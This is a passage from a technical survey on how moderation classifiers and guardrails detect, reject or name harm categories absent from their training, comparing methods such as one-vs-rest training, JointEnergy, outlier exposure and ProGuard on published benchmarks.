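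The softmax baseline again seems to have rejected very little. A perfect digit classifier that never rejected anything would score about 0.61 in the first test, slightly more than softmax did. In their ablation study, Jang and Kim set the softmax threshold to 0.5, which most inputs exceed, familiar or not, whereas DOC's thresholds were fitted to its own scores. So part of the gap probably comes from the choice of threshold.

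Their own method did better still, with 0.918 on digits and an average of 0.836 on CIFAR-10. It gives each class a small one-vs-rest network, scores the class by its logit minus the average of the other classes' logits, and sets thresholds that accept 95% of each class's training examples. The score is 4 − 1.75 = 2.25 for the threat and −4 + 6.25 = 2.25 for the casino request. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this score, just as it doesn't change softmax's output, yet the method beat DOC, which uses the logits' absolute level. This suggests that one-vs-rest training is valuable partly because it drives the wrong classes' logits far down on familiar inputs, which widens the gaps between logits. Reading each score on its own may matter less than the argument from normalization implies.

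Padhy and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing the loss and measuring AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

| AUROC | Softmax | One-vs-rest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images of house numbers | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Trained on CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Trained on CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images of house numbers | 0.64 | 0.67 |

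One-vs-rest training helped a great deal with the ten known classes of CIFAR-10 and very little with a hundred classes. This is mildly encouraging, because the number of harm categories is usually closer to ten. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, and the softmax classifier trained on CIFAR-10 may have been weak. The paper lists a small network for this test in one place and a much larger one in another, so it is hard to tell how well that baseline should have performed.

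Padhy and colleagues also tested text, using CLINC, a benchmark of short requests to a virtual assistant. It covers 150 intents (things a user may want done) and includes out-of-scope requests that match none of them. Accuracy on the known intents was 90.7% with one-vs-rest training and 90.2% with softmax. To test rejection, they kept only the requests above a given confidence and measured how many the classifier had labelled correctly, counting every out-of-scope request as an error. Plain one-vs-rest training did poorly at high confidence, where some out-of-scope requests scored as high as familiar ones. The version with distance-based logits was more robust, but its accuracy on known intents was slightly lower, at 88.9%.

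### When an input can have several labels

In the tests so far, each input had one correct class, but a message to a moderation service can violate several policies at once. Wang and colleagues tested their JointEnergy score, the sum of log(1 + exp(z)) over all the labels, on three collections of multi-label photographs. The following figures are FPR95 with familiar photographs as positives, so lower is better.

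| Training data | JointEnergy | Maximum logit | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 80 labels | 33.5% | 43.5% | 79.9% |
| PASCAL-VOC, 20 labels | 41.0% | 45.1% | 74.1% |
| NUS-WIDE, 81 labels | 49.0% | 56.5% | 88.5% |

The last column again applies softmax to the logits of a network trained with sigmoids, so it is not a fair test of softmax classifiers. This conversion makes a photograph look less familiar as the number of familiar objects in it increases.

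JointEnergy's advantage over the maximum logit is smaller and varies with the network. On MS-COCO it fell from 10 points to 3 (31.5% compared with 34.5%) when Wang and colleagues used a different architecture. The gain comes from adding evidence across labels. In one of their examples, a familiar photograph of a dog, a car, a chair and a person had a maximum logit of 1.63, while an unfamiliar one that resembled a bird had 2.14. Adding the evidence reversed the order, with 3.23 for the familiar photograph and 2.19 for the unfamiliar one. Adding the raw logits instead gave an FPR95 of 95.5% on MS-COCO, because the negative logits of all the absent labels outweighed the few positive ones.

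Training photographs in MS-COCO have about three labels on average. If most harmful messages violate only one policy, JointEnergy has less evidence to add up in moderation and should gain less. Overlapping categories are also a problem, because a single gory message counts twice when the list includes both violence and graphic violence. Like the energy score, JointEnergy can also overrate a request that touches on every category a little.

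Wójcik and colleagues proposed SLOVA, a score that, unlike JointEnergy, is high only when exactly one class fits. It multiplies the probability of one class by the probabilities that the others are absent. The threat with independent scores of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.82 gets 0.98 × 0.12 × 0.18, or about 0.02, almost the same as the casino request, whereas JointEnergy rates the threat as very familiar. SLOVA suits a classifier whose examples each have one label, because several high scores then indicate confusion. In moderation, a message may score high on several classes because it breaks several rules, so SLOVA would reject some of the clearest violations.

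Changing the network's features can also help. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept JointEnergy but limited how much the network's early layers can stretch or shrink the distances between inputs, so that different photographs stay apart. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data, this cut FPR95 by 11% on unfamiliar objects and by 54% on textures, relative to the previous best results. The gain was small on unfamiliar objects, which resemble a new kind of harm more closely than textures do.

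### What a better ordinary classifier achieves

Many comparisons test a new rejection method against an old softmax classifier, which can make the method look better than it is. Vaze and colleagues tested how much of the new method's advantage disappears when the softmax classifier is more accurate on the known classes. Across standard image benchmarks and three methods, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unseen ones.

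They then improved the softmax baseline with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images, and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. With 20 known and 180 unseen classes from TinyImageNet, the baseline's AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827. A leading specialized method improved from 0.782 to 0.825 with the same kind of training. Replacing the top probability with the maximum logit raised the baseline only to 0.830. On CIFAR-10, with six known and four unseen classes, better training raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.677 to 0.901, and the maximum logit raised it to 0.936.

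Vaze and colleagues suggest that a more accurate classifier is usually better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It would then tend to assign low confidence to unfamiliar inputs for the same reason it does to difficult familiar ones. They did not test DOC, so their results do not show that its advantage would disappear. But the gains from better training were larger than most of the gains from switching to one-vs-rest, and comparisons between classifiers with different accuracy are hard to interpret.

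Rejection seems to stop improving once a classifier is accurate enough. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image network, each trained differently on ImageNet. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, also pull the features closer together, which increases the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Operators should therefore improve a poor classifier first, but they should not expect better rejection from making a good one more accurate.

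The CLINC result of Padhy and colleagues is dated by this standard. They trained a four-layer language model from scratch and reached about 90% accuracy. Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026), in *DeepOpen*, combined four much stronger classifiers and labelled 98.0% of requests correctly across the same 150 intents. Their figure covers only known intents, so we don't yet know whether plain one-vs-rest training would still struggle with out-of-scope requests in a classifier that strong.

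Detection also depends more on how closely unseen classes resemble the known ones than on how many unseen classes there are. Vaze and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 bird species and measured an AUROC of 0.883 on unseen species that looked quite different from these, but 0.793 on similar ones. On ImageNet, raising the number of unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006, although the openness measure of Scheirer and colleagues rises from 18% to 59%. Close resemblance does less harm in moderation, because a classifier that fails to reject a new kind of threat that looks like a known one may still flag it as violence, so someone sees it, though under the wrong category.

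### Recent text comparisons and when independent scores help

Researchers working on intent detection now treat DOC mainly as a baseline. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) and *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) both list it as one, alongside softmax and OpenMax. Newer methods often avoid the half-space problem by drawing a closed boundary around each intent's training examples. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020), for example, uses a sphere and learns its size from the data.

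The ellipsoid paper still fixes the softmax threshold at 0.5. *IDALC* (2025) makes the comparison fairer by reporting softmax at its best threshold on three sets of user requests.

| Dataset | Softmax threshold | Softmax: accuracy / F1 | DOC: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 0.7 | 86.7% / 89.3% | 90.3% / 89.7% |
| ATIS | 0.3 | 85.7% / 86.3% | 88.9% / 87.2% |
| FB | 0.7 | 88.6% / 89.1% | 93.4% / 93.5% |

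DOC led on all three datasets by 3 to 5 points of accuracy, but its F1 lead was below one point on two of them. These margins are far smaller than those in Jang and Kim's tests, as one would expect if much of the earlier gap came from a poorly chosen threshold. The best softmax threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so no single default would have suited every dataset.

Softmax can also do well if the developer changes the training data. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) adds a "reject" class to a softmax classifier and trains it on general questions from another dataset and on artificial points made by mixing the features of two known intents. The classifier then rejects requests using a single threshold tuned only on known intents. The paper reports macro-F1 improvements over recent methods of 6 to 15% on known intents and 8 to 20% on out-of-scope ones. Using this method for moderation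 would take some care, because both kinds of training example may differ from new kinds of misuse. General questions are mostly harmless, and a mixture of violence and hate lies between those two categories, so it teaches the classifier to reject ambiguous threats more than casino requests.

Independent scores make sense for most moderation classifiers, even without a large gain in rejection. They allow a message to be flagged under several policies and let harmless training examples lower every score. In the tests by Padhy and colleagues, plain one-vs-rest training also did not reduce accuracy on the known intents of CLINC. An operator who already has a good softmax classifier with several harm categories has less reason to retrain it. Choosing its threshold from data and trying the maximum logit take much less work, and the *IDALC* results suggest that retraining might then add only a few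 points. Retraining makes more sense when there are few harm categories and messages often belong to several of them.

Fitted thresholds are worth trying wherever a classifier already produces independent scores, since they require no retraining and no examples of unseen harms. A developer should compare them with a fixed threshold of 0.5 on held-out harm categories, because fitting made the classifier slightly worse in the newsgroup results. The comparison should also include ordinary harmless messages in realistic numbers, because a moderation classifier that rejected every unfamiliar input would also reject harmless ones such as the cake recipe. The intent and newsgroup tests don't measure this error, since rejecting an unfamiliar input was always correct in them.

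## Why low scores on every harm category usually mean a harmless request

In the intent and newsgroup tests, every familiar input belongs to a known class, so low scores on every class suggest a new kind of input. In moderation, most familiar inputs belong to no harm category, so the cake recipe and the casino request may get equally low scores.

### Harmless requests and new harms get the same scores

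Wang and colleagues count an input to a multi-label classifier as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it has none of the labels in the training data. This definition suits photographs that each show at least one known object, and they excluded untagged photographs from one of their three collections. In moderation, a harmless message has no labels either, so their definition would make every harmless message OOD, even a recipe almost identical to hundreds in the training data.

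The scores below are illustrative, for a classifier with independent scores.

| Request | Violence | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Question about the rules of boxing | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Threat | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Casino request | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier rejects everything here except the threat. No threshold separates the casino request from the two harmless messages, because its highest score lies between theirs. JointEnergy ranks the three messages in the same order.

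Harmless requests far outnumber requests like the casino one, which makes this worse. Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 for known harms and 10 like the casino request, and the classifier gives high scores to all the known harms and low scores to everything else. The rule then rejects 9,900 requests, of which 10 are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read 990 requests on average to find each harmful one. An operator who treated all 9,900 as harmless would be right about 99.9% of the time.

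### A score for harmless requests

The developer can add a fourth score, trained to be high on harmless messages and low on violence, hate and self-harm. Low harm scores can then mean two things, depending on the new score.

| Request | Highest harm score | Harmless score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 0.01 | 0.97 | pass |
| Threat | 0.98 | 0.02 | flag as violence |
| Casino request, if its harmless score is low | 0.02 | 0.15 | reject |
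| Casino request, if its harmless score is high | 0.02 | 0.95 | pass |

If the casino request has a low harmless score, the operator can reject it without rejecting the recipe. A message that scores high on both harmlessness and a harm category, as a summary of a war film might, requires ambiguity rejection.

The training data doesn't ensure that the harmless score will be low on the casino request. The developer trained the classifier only to tell harmless messages from three known harms, and very different rules can do this equally well. Suppose the classifier's features count signs of the known harms and signs of everyday topics such as cooking or homework. It might compute the harmless logit as 3 − 2 × (signs of known harm), or as 2 × (signs of everyday topics) − 3.

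| Request | Signs of known harm | Signs of everyday topics | Score from absence of harm | Score from everyday topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Threat | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Casino request | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Question about restoring a harpsichord | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

Both formulas work for the recipe and the threat. The formula based on the absence of harm lets the casino request through. The one based on everyday topics rejects it, but it also rejects the harmless question about a harpsichord.

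A real classifier probably learns something closer to the absence of harm, because harmless messages have little else in common. Sangfor's guardrail had no separate harmless score, but its misses on gambling fit this explanation because they occurred despite training on the roughly 200,000 records that Ming and colleagues describe.

Training a classifier to give a harmless score requires a broad sample of ordinary traffic, which most operators have. But that sample may already contain examples of the new harm. If annotators have a list of the classifier's three categories and mark everything else as harmless, they will mark a casino request as harmless, and training will raise the harmless score of such requests. Annotators therefore need to look for harms outside the list.

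If the labels are good, a harmless score can catch new harms that look different from ordinary traffic. It is likely to miss a harmful request that uses ordinary wording and concerns a topic that also comes up in harmless conversation.

### A general harm score

A developer can instead train a general score for whether a message is harmful at all, and keep the category scores. If the general score is high and every category score is low, the output is "harmful, category unknown". The recipe passes because its general score is low, so the system doesn't need to determine whether it is familiar.

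LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier that the Singapore government uses, has a safe/unsafe output and outputs for six harm categories, all trained together on the same text features. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) added the safe/unsafe output because it improved accuracy, and they treat disagreements between it and the category outputs as inconsistencies to reduce. Across 43,075 texts from five benchmarks, the safe/unsafe output flagged 4.19% that no category output flagged. For another 0.70%, at least one category output flagged the text but the safe/unsafe output did not.

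Some of those extra flags were correct. One of the benchmarks, SORRY-Bench, contains only unsafe prompts, and the general output alone flagged 3.19% of them. However, the sample size suggests that Tan and colleagues left out prompts about harms outside their six categories, such as fake news. The general output was therefore probably catching weak cases of the listed harms. This is useful, but it does not show that the general output would catch a new kind of harm.

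Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested this more directly in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They trained a small safe/unsafe classifier on WildGuardMix, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, then retrained it after removing all examples of four randomly chosen harm topics.

| F1, in % | Trained with the topic | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
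| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier handled three of the topics about as well without training on them as it did with training. Some related material remained in the training data, including a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm. Copyright has less in common with the other topics. A request for the full text of a novel is harmful because of who owns the text, and the wording of the request may be ordinary.

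The same classifier also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe, and its scores on this task give some support to that explanation. Even with copyright examples in the training data, its F1 was 47.7% on copyright, compared with 67.6% to 76.8% on the other three topics.

The drop on copyright is larger than it appears from the F1 scores. The scores for each topic probably cover only harmful prompts, since some reach 100% while F1 on the whole test set was about 87%. If so, precision is always 1, and an F1 of 62.2% corresponds to a recall of 45%, down from 77%. The results for the four topics would then exclude false positives, so the classifier could have kept its recall on the other three partly by flagging more harmless prompts.

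Results at Sangfor were less encouraging. Before adding gambling to the guardrail's training, Ming and colleagues added three other new threats: requests in classical Chinese and two kinds of misinformation. Over those three updates, its F1 on gambling rose only from 52.4% to 60.0%. Training on gambling then raised it to 98.6%. What a guardrail learns about harm in general seems to carry over mainly to new harms that resemble something in its training data.

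A general harm score therefore needs harmful examples that are as varied as possible, including some that fit no category. Annotators can supply these if the labelling scheme lets them. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations and gave annotators an "Other" label for harms that the policy did not cover. They asked annotators to describe each such harm in their own words or pick it from a longer list. The researchers later sorted the descriptions into nine further categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation. Adding these categories raised a guard model's average F1 on four outside tests from 78.7% to 80.3%. Annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous content, whether or not the harm was new.

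The score must also be trained on harmless messages that sound harmful, or it may only detect alarming words. Islam and Surdeanu tested this with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The same classifier wrongly flagged 40.0% of these harmless questions after training on Aegis2.0, but only 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix. A classifier that depends on alarming words would also tend to miss the casino request, which contains hardly any.

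### Training on outliers and background examples

Another approach is to also train the classifier on examples from outside the known classes. Researchers call this outlier exposure or training with background examples, and Salehi and colleagues regard the two as sharing an idea. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) calls the outside classes used in training "known unknowns" and all the others "unknown unknowns". The method relies on the known unknowns being representative enough to prepare the classifier for the unknown unknowns.

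Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train with two losses:

total loss = loss on known examples + λ × loss on outliers

Here λ sets the weight of the outlier loss. For a softmax classifier, the outlier loss is lowest when every class gets the same probability, for example 0.25 each with four classes. A threshold on the top probability can then reject inputs that resemble the outliers.

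The text experiments used Wikipedia sentences as outliers and tested on other unfamiliar datasets. The figures below give the share of familiar texts wrongly rejected when the threshold is set to catch 90% of unfamiliar ones.

| Known data | Before outlier exposure | After |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC, questions sorted by type | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews sorted by sentiment | 74.9% | 27.3% |

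These are large gains, but the method needs a change before it can work with independent harm scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained an image classifier with independent scores to score outliers low on every class, which raised its AUROC from 0.888 to 0.971. But in moderation, harmless messages already train every harm score to be low, so giving outliers the same target would teach the classifier to score them like harmless messages. A moderation classifier therefore needs a harmless score, and training has to lower that score on outliers too.

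It is also unclear what should count as an outlier in moderation, since every message is either harmful or harmless. A developer has roughly three choices:

- Unusual harmless text, such as Wikipedia sentences, is easy to collect, but it trains the classifier to reject harmless messages on unusual topics.
- Harmful requests outside the list could help with new harms that resemble them. But a developer who has such examples can label them as harmful and train a general harm score, which is more informative than a reject output.
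- Random or garbled text avoids the question of harm, but a request for help with a casino looks nothing like it.

Experiments on images suggest that artificial outliers are a poor choice. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ordinary images, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of image. The variety of outliers mattered more. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.785 to 0.851, but going from 30 to 50 added only 0.002. A few dozen varied kinds of outlier may be enough, at least for small photographs.

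The outliers also have to resemble the known data. Dhamija and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits. Using handwritten letters as background examples made it robust to photographs, but using photographs did not make it robust to letters. Telling a photograph from a digit is so easy that the classifier learns little about what separates digits from similar images. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem with text, and their results improved greatly when they edited their Wikipedia outliers to look more like the known data.

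The outliers used to train a moderation classifier should therefore be chat requests of ordinary length and style. If they are encyclopedia sentences, the classifier can meet its training objective just by recognising encyclopedia prose. That might help with requests that are new in form, but not with the casino request.

Even suitable background examples may help only modestly when the classes are hard to tell apart. Dhamija and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it assigned 1% of unfamiliar images to a known class, then measured how many familiar images it still labelled correctly.

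| Training method | Digits, tested against Devanagari characters | CIFAR-10, tested against other kinds of photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 8% | 23% |
| Extra class for background examples | 75% | 34% |
| Equal probabilities on background examples | 96% | 35% |
| Equal probabilities and small features on background examples | 97% | 36% |

The photograph results are probably the better guide to moderation. That experiment took its background examples from half of the broad groups in CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, and its unfamiliar test images from the other half. Multiplying the softmax score by the size of the features raised the last figure in the table to 43%, but that still loses more than half of the familiar photographs.

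The digit results also show a weakness of the extra class. Dhamija and colleagues point out that it has to collect all unfamiliar inputs in one region of feature space, however little they have in common. Equal probabilities do not require this. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise found a reject class less effective than equal probabilities, even with outlier exposure. A developer training a softmax classifier with outliers should therefore probably start with equal probabilities, with "harmless" as one of the classes.

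### Recognising harm and recognising unfamiliarity

A classifier can catch an unseen harm by detecting that a request is harmful, as a general harm score does, or that it is unfamiliar. Methods for detecting unfamiliar requests include a harmless score with a reject region, outlier exposure with unusual text, and detectors that measure distance from the training data. The two approaches can give different results for the same request.

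| Request | Harmful | Unfamiliar to the example classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Help setting up an unlicensed casino | yes | yes |
| Help to stop gambling | no | yes |
| False health advice written as a plain statement | yes | perhaps not |
| Cake recipe | no | no |

A detector of unfamiliar requests cannot separate the first two requests, because both involve gambling, which is new to the classifier. When Ming and colleagues train the Sangfor guardrail on a new harm, they pair the harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic, such as messages that discourage gambling. If the harmless examples were unrelated, the guardrail could do well in training by flagging every message about gambling. But a developer can write these pairs only after discovering the harm. Until then, the detector will tend to flag requests from people seeking help with a gambling problem along with requests from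 people setting up casinos.

Checking whether a request is unfamiliar also misses new harms that resemble ordinary traffic. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that its developers update when a detector flags prompts as out-of-distribution. The detector flagged no examples of either kind of misinformation. For the other four threats, including gambling, it flagged 20% to 60% of the examples. About half of the examples in each batch were harmless, so even correctly identifying a request as unfamiliar did not show that it was harmful.

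A general harm score has the opposite weakness. It may miss a harm that has little in common with the known ones, such as copyright infringement, but it can flag ordinary-looking false health advice if its training data included similar falsehoods.

The two approaches miss partly different requests, so combining them should catch more. If a general harm score caught 45% of requests for some new harm, a detector of unfamiliar requests caught 40%, and their misses were independent, together they would catch 67%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a plainly worded request on a common topic, such as one for the full text of a novel, contains little that either could detect.

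## Tests on harm categories missing from training

A classifier can respond usefully to a request involving an unseen harm in three ways. It can flag the request as harmful, reject it by reporting that no known category fits, or name the new category. For the casino request, the right answers would be "harmful", "not violence, hate or self-harm" and something like "illegal gambling".

A classifier can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. If it labels the casino request as violence, it has flagged the request but not rejected it. If it rejects the casino request along with the cake recipe, it has failed to flag the casino request. Naming usually comes last, because a new name is needed only after the model has classified the request as harmful and found no match on its list.

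Tests also differ in what is new to the classifier. The strictest kind removes a category from the training data and retrains the classifier. Islam and Surdeanu did this with copyright and three other topics, and measured flagging. Other studies switch to a different dataset, delete a category from the list in the prompt, or reword a policy. These other methods can all leave examples of the supposedly new harm in the training data.

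### Fifty-five probes that measure nearly the same thing

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes one linear logit from a language model's internal activations. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons. Each probe has its own sigmoid, so the scores are independent. To decide whether a prompt was harmful, they took the highest of the 55 scores. This method could flag a new harm if it resembled any one of the known harms.

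The probes had a mean accuracy of 0.90 on held-out data from their own categories. The combined classifier had a mean accuracy of 0.65 on data from other sources, which consisted of 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school maths problems. Giving every prompt the same label would have scored 0.50. Most errors were missed harmful prompts, especially when the probes used the model's first or last layers.

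This test measured flagging, but not on held-out categories. HarmBench's categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation, probably overlap substantially with the 55 kinds of harm. The drop to 0.65 therefore mainly reflects a change of dataset and wording. The two figures also measure different things, since the first is for single probes and the second is for the maximum across probes.

The small training sets probably explain much of the drop. Each category had only 10 harmful prompts, with 10 ordinary instructions as safe examples. After Shah and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for validation and testing, each probe trained on the equivalent of about 16 prompts. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a huge number of planes would separate 8 harmful prompts from 8 safe ones, and many of those planes would reflect style or topic more than harm. Using the activations at every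 token only gave the probes more data points from the same prompts.

The 55 probes were also nearly the same. Shah and colleagues put the probes' weight vectors into one matrix and found that, in all layers but one, at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length lay along a single direction. If the vectors are equally long, their typical angle from that direction is 13° or less.

The likely reason is that each probe learned to separate its category from the same few safe prompts. One-vs-rest training would also have used the other 54 categories as negatives, but the probes apparently weren't trained that way. Without those negatives, a probe can succeed by learning whatever distinguishes harmful questions in general from ordinary instructions. Consistent with this, the weapons and data theft probes shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

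Probes that share a direction mostly make the same mistakes, so combining them produces fewer false positives than combining independent probes. If 55 probes each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts and their mistakes were independent, flagging on their maximum score would wrongly flag 42%. With a shared direction, the rate stays closer to that of a single probe. The maximum is then, in effect, a general harm score, which might also detect some new harms.

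The shared direction is a serious problem for rejection because the casino request would tend to score high on nearly all 55 categories or low on nearly all of them, and neither pattern shows that it is a new kind of harm. A developer who wants to use such probes for rejection should at least train each one against the other categories. The activations may contain enough information for this, since accuracy was still high when Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left.

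### OpenAI's moderation service inside and outside its list

In a larger test of flagging, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 24 moderation systems, including omni-moderation, the model behind OpenAI's moderation service. The test used 1,400 requests: 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones.

OpenAI's published list covers sexual content (with a subcategory for minors), hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and illicit advice. Eight of the benchmark's categories fit on it, although three fit only under illicit advice. The benchmark's other three categories have no clear place on it: privacy, harmful manipulation (scams, psychological manipulation and misinformation) and "integrity and quality" (plagiarism, fake credentials and spam).

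| Benchmark category | Place on OpenAI's list | Recall of omni-moderation | Mean recall of the 24 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | yes | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Harm to minors | yes | 95.0% | 90.6% |
| Self-harm | yes | 87.4% | 77.6% |
| Hate speech | yes | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| Sexual content | yes | 68.0% | 86.5% |
| Cyber offences | under illicit advice | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | under illicit advice | 88.0% | 90.5% |
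| Other illegal activities | under illicit advice | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Integrity and quality | no clear place | 47.2% | 65.7% |
| Privacy | no clear place | 46.2% | 76.1% |
| Harmful manipulation | no clear place | 38.0% | 74.4% |

On the eight categories on the list, omni-moderation averaged 85%, the same as the average for the 24 systems. On the other three, it averaged 44%, while the 24 systems averaged 72%. These three categories are harder for most systems, but that explains less than half of omni-moderation's drop.

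The 44% is still far above the 2.3% of harmless requests that omni-moderation flagged, so some detection ability carries over from the listed harms. It is close to the recall of Sangfor's guardrail on gambling (43%) and of Islam and Surdeanu's classifier on copyright (probably about 45%). Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a developer might reasonably expect an existing classifier to miss more than half the examples of a new harm that has little in common with the known ones.

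This comparison has a few weaknesses. A category missing from the published list may still have been in the training data. For example, OpenAI may have labelled some scams as illicit advice. The company may also have decided that the service need not flag plagiarism, in which case a low score is not an error. The service did poorly on sexual content even though it is on the list, but the benchmark's definition may be broader than OpenAI's, because it includes a request for advice on going unrecognised at an orgy. Waibl and colleagues chose only clearly harmless requests, so the 2.3% would probably be higher on borderline questions such as how to recognise a scam.

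Screening the chatbot's replies can help with some unlisted harms. Omni-moderation flagged 72% of the replies that violated privacy, compared with 46% of the requests. But it flagged only 32% of the replies on manipulation.

### Training a model to say that nothing on the list fits

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) directly tested rejecting and naming in *ProGuard*. The ProGuard model judges text and images and comes in versions with three and seven billion parameters. Its prompt contains a list of harm categories, as Llama Guard's does. The full list has 11 categories with 28 subcategories, and the training data has about 87,000 examples.

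Yu and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. For each example, they randomly shuffled the category numbers on the list, so that the model had to rely on the descriptions, and removed some of the categories. If an example shows animal abuse and that category is still on the list, the model should return its number. If the category is missing, the model should answer that the content is unsafe but outside the list, and suggest a category name.

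For unsafe content, the category part of the reward works as follows:

1. If the model is wrong about whether the right category is on the list, it gets 0.
2. If it is right about this, it gets 0.5.
3. It gets up to 0.5 more for returning the right number or, when the category is missing, for suggesting a name close in meaning to the missing one.

A model that always chose the nearest listed category would lose all of this part of the reward whenever the right category was missing from the list. To score names, Yu and colleagues wrote several synonyms for each category and used a language model to measure how similar the suggested name was to those synonyms. "Cruelty to animals" is one of the synonyms for animal abuse, so it would get the full 0.5.

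Llama Guard's training also removed categories from the prompt, but it made "safe" the correct answer for content in those categories. ProGuard still has to answer "unsafe" for such content, which is better for an operator who wants to catch new harms.

For the test, Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories at random and gave each model only unsafe content. The model had to decide whether any remaining category fitted. These are the F1 scores, in %:

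| Test set | ProGuard, 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 (text) | 63.6 | 35.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation (text) | 67.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 |
| ProGuard's own text | 56.9 | 31.7 | 17.1 |
| BeaverTails-V (text with images) | 63.1 | 51.1 | 43.2 |
| ProGuard's own text with images | 60.3 | 43.0 | 30.4 |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 66.9 | 57.1 | 19.4 |
| ProGuard's own images | 57.6 | 48.4 | 15.0 |

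ProGuard did better than both general models on every test set. Yu and colleagues explain that the general models tended to force content into one of the remaining categories. A general model given a list of categories may therefore be unreliable at reporting when nothing fits. Both of these models are old, though, and newer ones may do better.

ProGuard's scores are less impressive than the comparison makes them look. If removing half the categories made about half of the examples unlisted, a model that always answered "outside the list" would have 100% recall, about 50% precision and an F1 of about 67%. ProGuard matched or slightly exceeded that F1 on only two of the seven test sets. The 67% is approximate because the share of unlisted examples depends on which categories were removed. But part of ProGuard's lead may come from answering "outside the list" more often.

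Naming was harder still. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for suggested names ranged from 6 to 33 for ProGuard's larger version and from 4 to 36 for Gemini. GPT-4o-mini scored below 1 on six of the seven test sets. The scale is strict, because a name gets no credit unless it is fairly similar to the synonyms. When Yu and colleagues showed people pairs of suggested names, they picked the higher-scoring name more than 80% of the time. The scores are therefore reasonable for ranking names, but a low average does not mean reviewers would find the names useless.

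The test removed categories only from the prompt. ProGuard had already trained on labelled examples of its own categories and on material from Aegis2.0. The test therefore measures how well ProGuard compares content with a list, and a harm with no training examples would probably be harder to detect.

The test also skips ProGuard's first step in use, which is to decide whether a request is unsafe before considering its category. If ProGuard judged the casino request safe, it would never check whether gambling is on the list. Since every test example was unsafe, the F1 scores also don't measure how often ProGuard would label a harmless request as an unlisted harm.

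### Models that read the policy

Applying a written policy supplied as input is easier for a model than rejecting or naming. Once the operator has written "requests for help with running unlicensed gambling", the model only has to decide whether the casino request fits that description. The harm may still be missing from the training data, but the policy describes it.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reduces moderation to yes/no questions. The three-billion-parameter model takes a piece of content and a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and its score is a softmax over the logits for "yes" and "no". The model scores each question separately, so asking one question per category gives the equivalent of independent per-class scores, but it requires one run of the model per question.

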